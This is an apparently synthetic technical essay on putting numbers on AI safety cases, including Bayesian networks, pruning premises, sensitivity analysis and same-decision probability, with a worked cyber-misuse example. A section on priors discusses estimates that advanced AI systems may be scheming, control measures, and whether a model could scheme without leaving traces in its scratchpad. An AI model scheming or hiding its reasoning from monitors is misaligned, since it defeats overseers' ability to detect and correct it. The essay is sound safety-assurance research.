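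When every premise is necessary, adding one that is at all uncertain lowers the calculated confidence, so a thorough case can score lower than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the figure upwards to reward more careful reasoning. This seems the wrong remedy, because the careless case scores higher only by leaving out a premise, which amounts to treating it as certain. It would be better to put the premise back and lower that case's score. For the same reason, a developer could raise its calculated confidence by deleting doubtful premises. An honest way to raise it is to find a second line of argument that does not depend on the first, such as the safeguards in the cyber network.

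The calculation can also help a developer decide which defeaters to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that could force a major redesign. They rank the rest by a score:

(probability that the defeater is true + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

Each term can have its own weight, but in their example all the weights are 1. One defeater is that attacks can go undetected for weeks. Its probability is 0.75, refuting it would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25, and the effort is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a score of 1.38. The other defeater is that staff might not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure. It has a probability of 0.65, a confidence gain of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, which gives a score of 0.85. The developer should therefore investigate detection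 first.

The gains are at most about a tenth the size of the probabilities, so they hardly affect these scores. A likely but trivial defeater could therefore outrank an unlikely one that would ruin the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing how much the choice of weights matters. Multiplying probability by gain would be simpler, and here it would keep the same order while raising the ratio between the scores from less than two to about four.

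### When the prior decides the answer

All of these calculations start from a prior, and for some claims about AI there is little agreement on what that prior should be. In *How will we update about scheming?* (January 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that the first AI systems able to replace top human experts would be scheming. Greenblatt expects that estimates of this risk will still depend heavily on the prior, even after researchers gather more evidence.

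Greenblatt describes a scenario, with perhaps a 15% chance of happening, in which the system's architecture, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models are all reassuring. That could bring the probability of scheming down to about 3%. Greenblatt's threshold for a high-assurance safety case is a 0.25% chance of an existential catastrophe. Reaching that threshold from 3% would take further evidence or safeguards with a combined likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1 in favour of safety. Control measures might provide much of this, but Greenblatt gives a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction from control would be infeasible without making the company uncompetitive.

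Moving from 25% to 3% takes a likelihood ratio of about 11. The same evidence would leave assessors with other priors in very different places:

| Probability of scheming before the evidence | After the evidence | Further likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.5% | 37 |
| 25% | 3% | 12 |
| 10% | 1% | 4 |
| 2% | 0.2% | None |

An assessor who started at 2% would approve the system, while one who started at 25% would still be far from approving it, even though they agree about every piece of evidence. The calculation assumes that scheming always leads to catastrophe. Relaxing that assumption would lower all the risks, but the assessors would still disagree.

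They may also disagree about the evidence. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* cites as reassuring the scratchpads in which models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering. These contained no traces of scheming in ordinary training environments, even when the developer had not pressured the model to make its scratchpad look harmless. How much this should lower the probability of scheming depends on how often a scheming model would have left traces. Someone who thinks it usually would have should be much less worried, but someone who thinks it could have schemed without writing anything down should hardly change their mind.

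A reviewer therefore needs to see the prior and the likelihoods as well as the final probability. For a claim like this one, it would be more informative to report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own priors.

### Do the calculations deserve any trust?

Graydon and Holloway asked whether any published method could justify putting a safety-critical system into service. Their 2017 review, also in *Safety Science*, covered five methods based on Bayesian networks, six based on related theories of evidence, and one that used weighted averages. They slightly changed worked examples from the original papers to look for absurd results, and found them for nine of the twelve methods. Two other methods had no example that they could reproduce. They reproduced the example for the last, Hobbs and Lloyd's noisy-AND and noisy-OR method, but could not turn it into a plausible counterexample.

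The simplest case concerns the method based on averages. It scores each claim from −2 for "strongly unsatisfied" to 2 for "strongly satisfied". Suppose that a system has ten hazards, and that nine of them have excellent evidence and score 2. For the tenth, the only evidence is the opinion of the engineer responsible, who thinks that the hazard probably has not been dealt with. It scores −1. The claim that all the hazards are under control gets the average:

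(9 × 2 − 1) / 10 = 1.7

The top-level claim, that the system is safe, rests equally on this claim and on the claim that the engineers found every significant hazard, which scores 2. The top-level claim therefore scores 1.85, close to the maximum, even though the only person who looked at the tenth hazard thinks it is still there.

Now suppose the engineers describe the first nine hazards as a single hazard. The average for the hazards falls to (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and the score for the whole system falls to 1.25, even though neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

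Bayesian networks can produce equally strange results. In one published network, confidence that a system was safe was 89.5% when confidence in the completeness of the hazard list was 85%. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, confidence in safety rose to 90.0%. When they lowered confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. The three results lie on a straight line, which implies that the network's probability tables make the system 90% likely to be safe if the list is complete and 86.4% likely if it is not. Bayes' rule was applied correctly, but the tables made the completeness of the list almost irrelevant. In the cyber network, by contrast, confidence in S can never exceed confidence that the list of threats is complete.

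Bloomfield and Rushby answered these objections in 2025. They argue that neither argument would have reached the calculation stage under Assurance 2.0, because an assessor would not have accepted a hazard that the engineer thought was still present, or a hazard list with 0.1% confidence. They would also multiply confidence in safety by confidence in the list, which gives 76.5% in the original example and 0.09% in the extreme one.

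Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about how an assessor divides up the hazards. Their method also sometimes averages confidence across sub-claims, a kind of calculation that Graydon and Holloway had already criticised. Two sub-claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If an assessor splits the first into ten parts, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because each part would have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence. A better answer is that the sub-claims should not all have equal weight. Their formula can weight each one by its share of the risk, and if the ten parts together keep the weight of the original sub-claim, the average stays at 72.5%. Somebody then has to justify the unequal weights.

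The larger objection remains that Graydon and Holloway found almost no evidence that any of the methods gives accurate answers. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as a student's own judgements of the same argument differed between two attempts. But the researchers tested the method on the same data they had used to set its parameters. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not measure accuracy.

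Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests. Different assessors should get similar results from the same argument. Different but acceptable arguments about the same system should also give similar results. And systems that score higher should have fewer accidents. The accident test would be slow, since accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety cases confidential. The other two would be feasible for frontier AI now if several teams worked on one case.

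Working engineers tend to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. The practitioner with the positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions about the probabilities.

Words can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers read different things into the phrase "fair chance", and that this contributed to the failure. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, however, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities in their own example network were "plucked from the air", and they value the relationships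 among the numbers more than the numbers themselves. That is reasonable, provided nobody then approves a system on the basis of a figure like 0.951.

### What the methods do with ignorance

A probability of 0.5 may come from a lot of evenly balanced evidence or from no evidence at all. Several alternatives to Bayesian networks distinguish these two cases.

In Dempster-Shafer theory, an assessor can leave some belief uncommitted. For example, they might assign 0.5 to "the safeguards work", 0.1 to "they do not" and the remaining 0.4 to "either". The claim that the safeguards work then has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 0.9, which is 1 minus the belief that they do not work. The 0.4 difference measures the assessor's ignorance.

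Subjective logic, which Herd and colleagues use, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An assessor can calculate them from the amount of evidence for the claim (*r*) and against it (*s*):

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With 50 observations for the claim and 50 against, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. If the starting probability is 0.5, both opinions translate into a probability of 0.5, but new evidence would shift the second much less. The formulas count observations the same way whether or not they are independent, so 50 tests that all relied on the same poor elicitation would look like strong evidence unless the assessor adjusted for the shared flaw.

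Certus, a method by Diemert and Weber, replaces most of the numbers with nine levels of belief that run from "reject" to "certain". The middle level, "uncertain", represents ignorance. The assessor writes a rule for each step, such as giving a claim the lowest level among its supports, instead of applying one fixed formula.

These distinctions help readers but leave open where the inputs come from. Dempster-Shafer methods can also hide a bad result. In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples with 21 hazards, belief in the main claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77 despite strong evidence that one hazard remained. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, belief fell to 0.08. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such methods try to judge the logic, the counterarguments and the strength of the evidence all at once.

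A Bayesian assessor can represent ignorance too, by giving a range or a distribution instead of a single number. Herd and colleagues explain that each opinion in subjective logic corresponds to a particular probability distribution, which is narrower when there is more evidence.

### How much work the numbers take

Diemert and Weber estimated the effort involved in putting numbers on a whole case. They collected the sizes of six published cases, which ranged from 261 to 503 nodes, with an average of 370. They then modelled an argument of about that size, with 357 nodes, and counted the decisions that an assessor would have to make:

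| Method | Decisions at worst | Decisions on average | Time on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (Hobbs and Lloyd) | 971 | 480 | about 14 hours |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | about 26 hours |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | about 13 hours |

They modelled the times rather than observing anyone at work, assuming five minutes for each decision about a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step in the argument. In the Bayesian case, the 132 pieces of evidence account for 11 of the 14 hours, so the total depends mostly on the five-minute figure. Five minutes may be enough to check that someone signed a document, but not to judge how well a team elicited a model's capabilities. At an hour per piece of evidence, the total would be about 135 hours.

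The average also assumes that the assessor fully specifies only one step in five. For the rest, the assessor chooses between noisy-AND and noisy-OR, and software divides the weight equally among the supporting claims. Equal weights are convenient, but they produced the 1.85 for a system with an uncontrolled hazard. The model also treats the argument as a tree, so it leaves out the work of finding shared assumptions and estimating their effects.

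## Which premises can be removed while confidence stays in the target range?

A developer that has filled in a whole network can also use it to shorten the argument by pruning, which means removing premises and recalculating confidence in the top-level claim after each removal. The developer leaves a premise out if confidence stays within a target range. The reviewer then reads only the shortened argument.

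Nobody appears to have published a study on removing premises from a Bayesian safety case for a frontier AI system. The evidence comes from small worked examples and from computer scientists who simplified Bayesian networks for other reasons, usually because the calculations needed too much memory.

The RobotCorp trial comes closest to answering this question. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published its safety case as a high-level summary and as a full version with the side-claims, defeaters and evidence that the summary leaves out. But the case has no confidence figure, so nobody can say how those omissions affect confidence. In the cyber network, the claim that the threat list is complete (C) is a similar side-claim, and leaving it out changes confidence more than leaving out one of the two tests.

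### The problem, stated exactly

Write *e* for the observations. Under the full argument, confidence in the top-level claim is P(S | *e*), which is 0.951 in the cyber network. The target range runs from *L* to *U*. For each premise, the developer chooses whether to keep it and, if not, how to remove it. Any set of choices *R* produces a reduced network with its own confidence, P*ᵣ*(S). The developer's problem is to

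minimise the total cost of the premises that remain, subject to *L* < P*ᵣ*(S) < *U*

The simplest approach is to weight every premise equally, which yields the shortest argument. Weighting premises by the hours needed to review them would be more realistic and may give a different answer. Judging elicitation takes far longer than checking a test record, so a developer who minimised hours would try to remove the premise about elicitation (H) first.

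The lower limit stops the developer from cutting so much that the argument no longer supports the release. The upper limit is needed because some removals raise confidence, and a reduced argument with a confidence of 0.99 would overstate what the evidence supports. Without an upper limit, the developer could assume that every premise is true, report a confidence of 1 and leave no premises for the reviewer to check.

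The examples below use a range of 0.93 to 0.97, excluding the endpoints, which is about two percentage points either side of the full value. This range is fairly loose in terms of doubt, because one acceptable reduced argument could leave a 3.1% chance that S is false and another 6.9%. The right width depends on the decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote the long RobotCorp case for a manager deciding whether to fund further work, who could tolerate a wider range than someone deciding whether to deploy.

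### What "removing a premise" can mean

Crossing out a box on a diagram can stand for any of four calculations:

- **Ignoring an observation.** The assessor stops entering the result of a test. Ignoring the second test (E2) lowers P(S) from 0.951 to 0.938.
- **Averaging over a node.** The assessor takes the node out and builds its probabilities into the tables of its neighbours. Done exactly, this changes no other probability in the network.
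- **Assuming a premise true.** The assessor sets its probability to 1. Assuming C raises P(S) to 0.980.
- **Deleting a line of support.** The claim has to stand without it. Deleting the safeguards (B) lowers P(S) to 0.874.

How the assessor removes B, the premise that the safeguards work, has a large effect on P(S), the probability that the release is acceptable. If the assessor averages over B, P(S) stays at 0.951, and the table for S gains a row with a probability of 0.8 for the case where the model is dangerous and the threat list is complete. P(S) is 0.970 if the assessor assumes that the safeguards work and 0.874 if the assessor deletes them.

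Removing a necessary premise raises confidence, because it amounts to assuming the premise is true, but removing one of several alternative premises lowers confidence. A reader who sees only the shortened diagram can't tell which kind was removed.

Averaging over a removed node loses no accuracy, but it moves the complexity into links between the remaining nodes. *Reduction of Computational Complexity in Bayesian Networks through Removal of Weak Dependences* (Kjærulff, 1994) gives the rule for redrawing the diagram. All the nodes that the removed node pointed to must be joined to one another, and every node that pointed to the removed node must now point to each of those nodes.

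In the cyber network, H points to both tests, so averaging over H requires adding an arrow from E1 to E2. The new table records that a dangerous model passes the second test 54% of the time if it passed the first, and 11% of the time if it failed the first. The result is still 0.951, but a reviewer would no longer see why the two tests are linked.

An assessor who forgot the new arrow would double-count the tests and put P(S) at 0.963. Checking P(S) against the target range would not reveal the mistake, because 0.963 is within the range.

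### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis measures how much the conclusion moves when one input changes a little. For the cyber network, the rule for S gives the answers directly:

sensitivity to C = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) = 0.980

sensitivity to A = P(C) × (1 − P(B)) = 0.194

sensitivity to B = P(C) × (1 − P(A)) = 0.096

P(A) here is the value after both tests. Raising confidence in C by one percentage point would add 0.98 points to P(S), and the same change in B would add about 0.1 points. H does not appear in the rule for S, but it affects P(S) through the tests. Raising its prior by one point would add about 0.16 points, more than the same change in B.

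It would be natural to remove the premise with the lowest sensitivity, which is B. That would be a mistake, because removing a premise is a large change and sensitivity describes a small one. The effect depends on the sensitivity multiplied by how far the removal moves the probability:

| Removal | Sensitivity | Movement | Change in P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume C | 0.980 | C rises from 0.97 to 1 | +0.029 |
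| Ignore E2 | 0.194 | A falls from 0.901 to 0.837 | −0.012 |
| Delete B | 0.096 | B falls from 0.8 to 0 | −0.077 |

Deleting B lowers P(S) the most of the three, despite B's low sensitivity, because B's probability drops the furthest. Multiplying sensitivity by the drop gives the exact change for a single removal, since P(S) is linear in each of A, B and C while the other two stay fixed.

The sensitivities stop being exact once the developer removes two parts of the argument. With B gone, the sensitivity to A rises from 0.194 to 0.97, because the whole case depends on the model being harmless. Adding the separate effects of deleting B and ignoring E2 gives a P(S) of 0.861, but the correct figure is 0.812.

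Safety engineers use sensitivity analysis mainly to decide where further work would be useful, so rough inputs are enough. Hobbs and colleagues treat confidence values only as starting points to vary, and they compare ratios instead of relying on absolute values. They warn that software easily turns several estimates like "about 80%" into 73.3662625% when the inputs justify only "about 75%". Pruning to a target range, however, depends on the absolute values. A range four points wide is meaningful only if those values are accurate to within a point or two, and few expert judgements are that accurate.

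### Pruning the cyber network

Suppose the developer may assume C, assume H, delete B, ignore E1 or ignore E2, in any combination. The two tests are interchangeable, so the table shows only E2:

| Removed | P(S) | Within 0.93 to 0.97? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.951 | Yes |
| E2 ignored | 0.938 | Yes |
| H assumed | 0.968 | Yes |
| C assumed | 0.980 | No, too confident |
| B deleted | 0.874 | No |
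| C assumed and E2 ignored | 0.967 | Yes |
| H assumed and E2 ignored | 0.952 | Yes |
| H assumed and B deleted | 0.959 | Yes |

Five possible removals give 32 combinations, few enough to check them all. Apart from the full argument, eight combinations keep confidence in the target range, and each involves at most two removals.

Some combinations of changes are acceptable even though one of the changes is not on its own. Assuming only C makes the argument too confident, but also ignoring a test brings confidence back down to 0.967. The reviewer would then read an argument with less evidence and one more unexamined assumption, yet under the rule it would count as an improvement on the argument that only assumed C.

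The short version whose confidence is closest to the full argument's has the same defect. Assuming H raises P(S) by 0.017, and ignoring E2 then lowers it by 0.016, leaving it at 0.952, within about 0.001 of its original value. Confidence in A also barely changes, from 0.901 to 0.905. But the full argument includes two tests and an explicit doubt about how the testers ran them. The short version has only one test and omits the doubt, even though the test would be worthless if H were false. A developer who checked only the top-level figure would think this was the most faithful short version.

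Assuming H and deleting B gives a confidence of 0.959, whereas adding up their separate effects would predict 0.891, well below the range. Once H is certain, the two tests are strong enough to support the case without safeguards. The reviewer then reads nothing about the safeguards or the quality of the elicitation.

To limit cancellation, the developer could require P(S) to stay in range after every step. This would not help much here. Ignoring E2 gives 0.938 and then assuming C gives 0.967, both in range, and the developer could reach the other two pairs through 0.968, which is also in range. A better check is to add the absolute sizes of the changes. For H and E2 the total is 0.033, more than the distance from 0.951 to either limit.

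### Main claims and backup claims

A developer who may assume any premise can remove far more of the argument. If the developer assumes A, P(S) equals P(C), or 0.970, which is exactly the upper limit, so the strict rule just excludes it. A limit of 0.971 would allow it, and the developer could then also drop B, H and both tests, because they would have no effect on P(S). The reviewer would receive only the claims that the threat list is complete and the model is harmless. Assuming B has the same effect.

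*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) discusses the same problem in ordinary safety cases. An engineer may have evidence that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in 10 million, and weaker evidence that it would be at most 1 in 10,000 even if the first claim were wrong. If the first claim were certain, the backup claim would be unnecessary. Regulators still like to see backup claims, and Strigini thinks they are right to.

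His figures for aircraft show why. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, and the other 10% turn out much worse, at 1 in 100. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which sort it is faces a risk of about

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

If a backup claim guaranteed that even the bad models were no worse than 1 in 10,000, the total would fall to about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times lower. Assuming the main claim is true would hide that improvement. Strigini adds that a backup claim helps most at the start, before a system has a record of safe operation, which is when a regulator looks at a new AI model.

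A sensible rule would therefore forbid the developer from assuming any claim the argument is supposed to establish, such as A or B. Premises like C and H are harder to classify because they are background conditions in the diagram but are also among the things a sceptical reviewer would most want to check.

### Order and search

Real cases are too large for anyone to try every combination, so a developer would probably go through the premises one at a time, keeping each removal that leaves P(S) in range. The result then depends on the order:

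| Order tried | Removals kept | What the reviewer can still question | P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, H, E2, B, E1 | H assumed, E2 ignored | C, B and one test | 0.952 |
| E2, C, H, B, E1 | C assumed, E2 ignored | B, H and one test | 0.967 |
| H, B, C, E2, E1 | H assumed, B deleted | C and both tests | 0.959 |

No more premises can be removed in any of the three rows. In the top row, the developer tries C first and keeps it because assuming it would put confidence at 0.980, outside the target range. In the middle row, the developer has already dropped a test before trying C, so assuming C keeps confidence within the range. A developer who would rather not discuss elicitation can therefore avoid it by trying H early. Fixing the order before anyone has seen the numbers would prevent this.

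The alternative is to remove whichever premise changes P(S) least at each step. In the cyber network, this method removes a test and then H, reaching the maximum of two removals. It isn't guaranteed to reach the maximum in a larger network, where an early removal that changes P(S) only slightly can block a better combination later.

The six published cases that Diemert and Weber collected contain 110 pieces of evidence on average. If the developer may keep or ignore each piece, there are 2¹¹⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³³. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 million billion years. Removing pieces one at a time would take at most 6,105 recalculations (110 for the first removal, 109 for the second and so on). A compromise is to check every combination of up to five removals. There are about 128 million of these, and checking a thousand per second would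 take a day and a half.

Searching is easier when every permitted removal lowers confidence. If ignoring two tests takes P(S) below the target range, ignoring a third cannot bring it back, so the program can skip every larger combination that includes those two. This shortcut is unreliable when assumptions are also allowed, because they can raise confidence. Deleting B gives 0.874, which is below the range, but also assuming H gives 0.959, which is within it. A program that stopped after deleting B would miss that combination.

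When every premise is necessary, removing any of them raises confidence. Barrett and colleagues analysed a seven-day claim about detecting a novel attack and shutting the system down. It has seven necessary inputs and a calculated confidence of 0.17. Removing one of the most certain inputs, at 0.9, would raise the confidence to 0.19, and removing the least certain, at 0.6, would raise it to 0.29. With a target range of 0.15 to 0.19, the developer could not remove any input, because even 0.9 is not close enough to certainty.

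An argument with 100 independent and necessary premises, each with a confidence of 99.95%, also gives a confidence of 0.951 in the conclusion. Removing one premise raises this by only about 0.0005, and the developer could remove 39 before confidence reached 0.97. Each removal looks negligible and the final figure is acceptable, but the reviewer doesn't see 39 of the 100 premises that have to be true. For this kind of argument, a limit on the number of assumptions removed would protect the reviewer better than a limit on the change in confidence.

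### Checking the answer against different inputs

Since the inputs are uncertain, the developer should also check that a reduced argument stays in range when they change. Suppose that experts disagree about the safeguards and put B anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. The full argument then gives a P(S) between 0.941 and 0.960, comfortably in range. Several of the reduced arguments do less well:

| Removed | P(S) if B is 0.7 | P(S) if B is 0.9 | Always in range? |
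|---|---|---|---|
| E2 ignored | 0.923 | 0.954 | No |
| C assumed and E2 ignored | 0.951 | 0.984 | No |
| H assumed | 0.967 | 0.969 | Yes |
| H assumed and E2 ignored | 0.942 | 0.961 | Yes |
| H assumed and B deleted | 0.959 | 0.959 | Yes |

All three remaining arguments assume H. They are stable partly because this assumption makes the evidence for A look strong, so P(S) depends less on the safeguards. Repeating the exercise for H would not change their P(S), which no longer depends on H. The developer has to vary the inputs of the full argument and measure how far its P(S) moves from theirs.

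The same exercise is only as reliable as its list of inputs. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the shared factors behind a body of evidence are potentially endless. For example, if a piece of test equipment might be faulty, so might its supplier's quality control, and the supplier of its components. They also found it tedious to record such factors by hand, although they expect software could collect most of them from a company's records.

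### General results on simplifying networks

The mathematics of simplifying Bayesian networks is more than thirty years old, but it mostly concerns removing arrows. An arrow is worth removing if it represents a weak dependence. Kjærulff's method measures the dependence between two nodes once the other nodes in the same group are known, and removes the weakest links first. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution *P* and the simplified one *Q*:

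D = Σ *P*(*x*) × log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

The sum runs over every combination of states *x*. Divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and the divergences from successive removals add up. It also limits the error in any probability within the group of nodes that the link belonged to:

error ≤ √(D / 2)

Kjærulff applied this to four networks built for practical use, removing links until the total divergence reached 0.001. At that divergence, the formula limits the error to about 2%.

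| Network | Links removed | Reduction in numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph node disease | 26 | 36.4% |
| Nerve disorders, part 1 | 145 | 34.3% |
| Nerve disorders, part 2 | 190 | 96.0% |
| Water treatment plant | 126 | 97.2% |

The third network shrank from 184 million stored numbers to 7 million, which made exact calculation possible. These savings help a computer but would do little for a human reviewer, because removing a link leaves the statements at both ends in place, and the network still had about 190 nodes to read. Kjærulff attributes the two largest savings partly to fixing some nodes at their "normal" state, which is the same operation as assuming a premise is true.

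In the cyber network, Kjærulff's test would be stricter than the target range, because its divergence covers every probability in the network and the range applies only to P(S). Cutting the arrow from H to E2 produces a divergence of 0.083, more than eighty times the cap, so the test would reject the cut. P(S) would still be within the target range, at 0.963.

*Approximating Bayesian belief networks by arc removal* (van Engelen, 1997) is closer to the pruning problem. The user sets a maximum absolute error for the network's prior and posterior probabilities, and the method removes a set of arrows that keeps the error within that limit. For P(S), the target range corresponds to a maximum error of about 0.02. *An Analysis of Bayesian Network Model-Approximation Techniques* (Santana and Provan) reports that, on several large networks, deleting arrows gave more accurate results than learning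 a simpler network from samples of data.

A safety case consists almost entirely of posterior probabilities, and Kjærulff warns that the 2% limit is only a rough guideline once evidence arrives. Divergence is an average, so it can stay small while the probability of a rare combination of states changes a lot, and in a safety case the rare combinations are often the dangerous ones. For example, raising a combination's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 produces a divergence of only 0.0007. After evidence that is 1,000 times more likely under that combination, its probability is 9% in the original network and 50% in the simplified one.

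Chan and Darwiche (2005), in *A distance measure for bounding probabilistic belief change*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. It compares the state whose probability grew by the largest factor with the state whose probability shrank by the largest factor:

d = log max [*Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*)] − log min [*Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*)]

The odds of any statement, given any evidence, can then change by at most a factor of e^d, if d is calculated with natural logarithms. If an assessor raises the prior for H from 0.9 to 0.95, its odds go from 9 to 19, a factor of 2.1. The odds of S can change by no more than that factor, so P(S) must be between 0.90 and 0.98. Recalculating the network gives 0.959, which is within those bounds. But the bounds in this example are wider than the target range, so the developer would have to recalculate anyway.

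Neither measure gives any guarantee when the developer assumes a premise true. Every state in which the premise is false drops to zero, and both D and d become infinite. A simpler argument does provide a limit. For any premise X, with all probabilities taken after the evidence,

P(S | X) − P(S) = P(not X) × [P(S | X) − P(S | not X)]

The difference in the brackets is at most 1, so treating X as true changes confidence by no more than the probability that X is false. For C, this limit is 0.03 and the actual change is 0.029. For H, the limit is 0.18 and the actual change is 0.017.

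*Approximations in Bayesian Belief Universes for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Jensen and Andersen, 1990) describes a related method that sets the probabilities of rare cases to zero. Kjærulff found that it worked better than link removal on some networks and worse on others, and recommends removing the weak links first. In a safety case, a developer who chose the rare cases before seeing the test results would underestimate how much probability the method discards, because the results raised the probability of poor elicitation from 0.10 to 0.18.

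Most of this work aims to make calculation faster, but Renooij, in *Bayesian Network Sensitivity to Arc-Removal*, wants networks that experts can understand, since experts tend to draw too many arrows. Removing an arrow means replacing several probabilities in a table with one new number, and Renooij calculates how a chosen output depends on that number. In a four-node example, the output was originally 0.58. Call the new number *x*. After the removal, the output is

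(0.54 − 0.48*x*) / (0.86 − 0.68*x*)

Before any evidence arrives, setting *x* to 0.72 keeps the whole network closest to the original but changes the output from 0.58 to 0.52. Setting *x* to 0.49 restores the output exactly but leaves the network nearly three times as far from the original by the same measure. A developer who can adjust what remains after pruning can nearly always reproduce the original confidence, so a reviewer should give little weight to a matching confidence.

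## What can a reduced argument hide?

In the cyber network, the reduced argument that comes closest to the full one assumes that capability elicitation was adequate (H) and ignores the second test (E2). It gives a confidence of 0.952, against 0.951 for the full argument. Suppose someone discovers after the release that the testers had been using a broken tool, so H is false. In the full network, the assessor sets H to false, which makes both tests uninformative, and confidence in the top-level claim falls to 0.873, its value before the tests. The reduced network has no node for H, so confidence stays at 0.952. Unless the developer listed H as an assumption, a reader might not realise that the broken tool matters.

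### Would the decision survive?

Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi proposed a measure for this kind of fragility in 2010. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, define it as the probability that a decision would stay the same if the decision-maker learned some facts that are still unknown. For approval at a threshold *T*, with evidence *e* and an unknown premise X,

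same-decision probability = Σ P(*x* | *e*) × [1 if P(S | *e*, *x*) ≥ *T*, otherwise 0]

The sum runs over the possible states *x* of the premise. Suppose that the regulator approves the release if confidence is 0.93 or higher. If the regulator could find out whether H is true, one of two things would happen:

| Finding | Probability | P(S) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation was adequate | 0.82 | 0.968 | Approve |
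| Elicitation failed | 0.18 | 0.873 | Refuse |

The same-decision probability is 0.82, so there is an 18% chance that learning about H would reverse the approval.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the same-decision probability with two sensors, each of which might read correctly, read incorrectly or be stuck on "positive". Both read positive, which gives 88% confidence in the hypothesis, above the 60% threshold, and the same-decision probability is 97.5%. A sensor stuck on "positive" is much like a test with poor elicitation, which nearly every model passes. But each sensor can break separately, and the chance that both are stuck is only about 2%, whereas in the cyber network a single failure ruins both tests.

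The same calculation for the other premises shows why pruning by the change in confidence is risky:

| Premise | Change in P(S) if assumed true | P(S) if false | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation was adequate (H) | +0.017 | 0.873 | 18% |
| The safeguards stop misuse (B) | +0.019 | 0.874 | 20% |
| The model cannot materially help an attacker (A) | +0.019 | 0.776 | 10% |
| The list of threats is complete (C) | +0.029 | 0 | 3% |

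Every figure in the third column is below 0.93, so the last column is also the chance that learning whether that premise is true would reverse the approval. Of the four premises, H is the second most likely to reverse it, although H looks like the safest to assume because assuming it changes confidence the least. P(S) is an average over the cases where H holds and the cases where it fails, and assuming H removes only the cases where it fails.

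The result changes again if the regulator can investigate two premises. If elicitation failed but the safeguards work, P(S) is 0.970. If the safeguards fail but elicitation was adequate, it is 0.959. It drops below the threshold, to 0.485, only if both fail, and the chance of that is 3.6%. A regulator who discovers that elicitation failed should therefore check the safeguards before refusing. One of the acceptable reduced arguments assumes H and deletes the safeguards, so its reader could not check them.

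Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, studies how the measure changes with the threshold. In the cyber network, with a threshold of 0.87, nothing the regulator could learn about H would reverse the approval. At 0.96, the full argument falls short of the threshold, and there is an 82% chance that learning about H would turn the refusal into an approval.

A wide margin does not guarantee a stable decision either. In one example from Chen and colleagues, confidence is 0.775 against a threshold of 0.5, but further observations have a 22% chance of reversing the decision. In another, confidence is only 0.599, but no further observation could reverse the decision.

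A developer might instead check whether the full and reduced arguments support the same decision today. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) does this for two versions of a network for detecting tampering, and finds that they always support the same decision at thresholds of about 0.26 or more. The full and reduced cyber arguments would pass this check almost perfectly, since they disagree only at thresholds between 0.951 and 0.952. But the check uses only existing evidence, and the problems with the reduced argument appear when new evidence arrives.

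Calculating the same-decision probability for many unknown premises at once is very hard. The exact algorithm by Chen and colleagues handled artificial networks of up to 100 variables, but published safety cases average 370 nodes. Checking premises one at a time takes only two recalculations each.

### What else the top-level figure leaves out

H is a shared assumption that can affect more than one safety case. If the same team tested five models, one flaw in its methods would weaken all five cases. A regulator who received five reduced arguments, each at 0.952, would have no reason to connect them.

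A reduced argument can also hide unresolved defeaters. In the full argument, H has a probability of 0.82, so a reader can see that the doubt about elicitation is still open. Once the developer assumes H, the reader can't tell whether that doubt is still open or was investigated and refuted. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that developers document defeaters inconsistently, which makes it possible to game an audit. It also calls for a record of the challenges that the developer rejected, because those can be as informative to an auditor as the accepted ones.

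A reduced argument can also hide the spread of expert opinion, even when its figure matches the full argument's. Suppose that experts put the prior for H anywhere from 0.70 to 0.98. The full argument then gives a P(S) between 0.924 and 0.964, so some of the experts would refuse the release. The reduced argument gives 0.952 whichever prior is used, so its reader would not see that the experts disagree about whether to approve.

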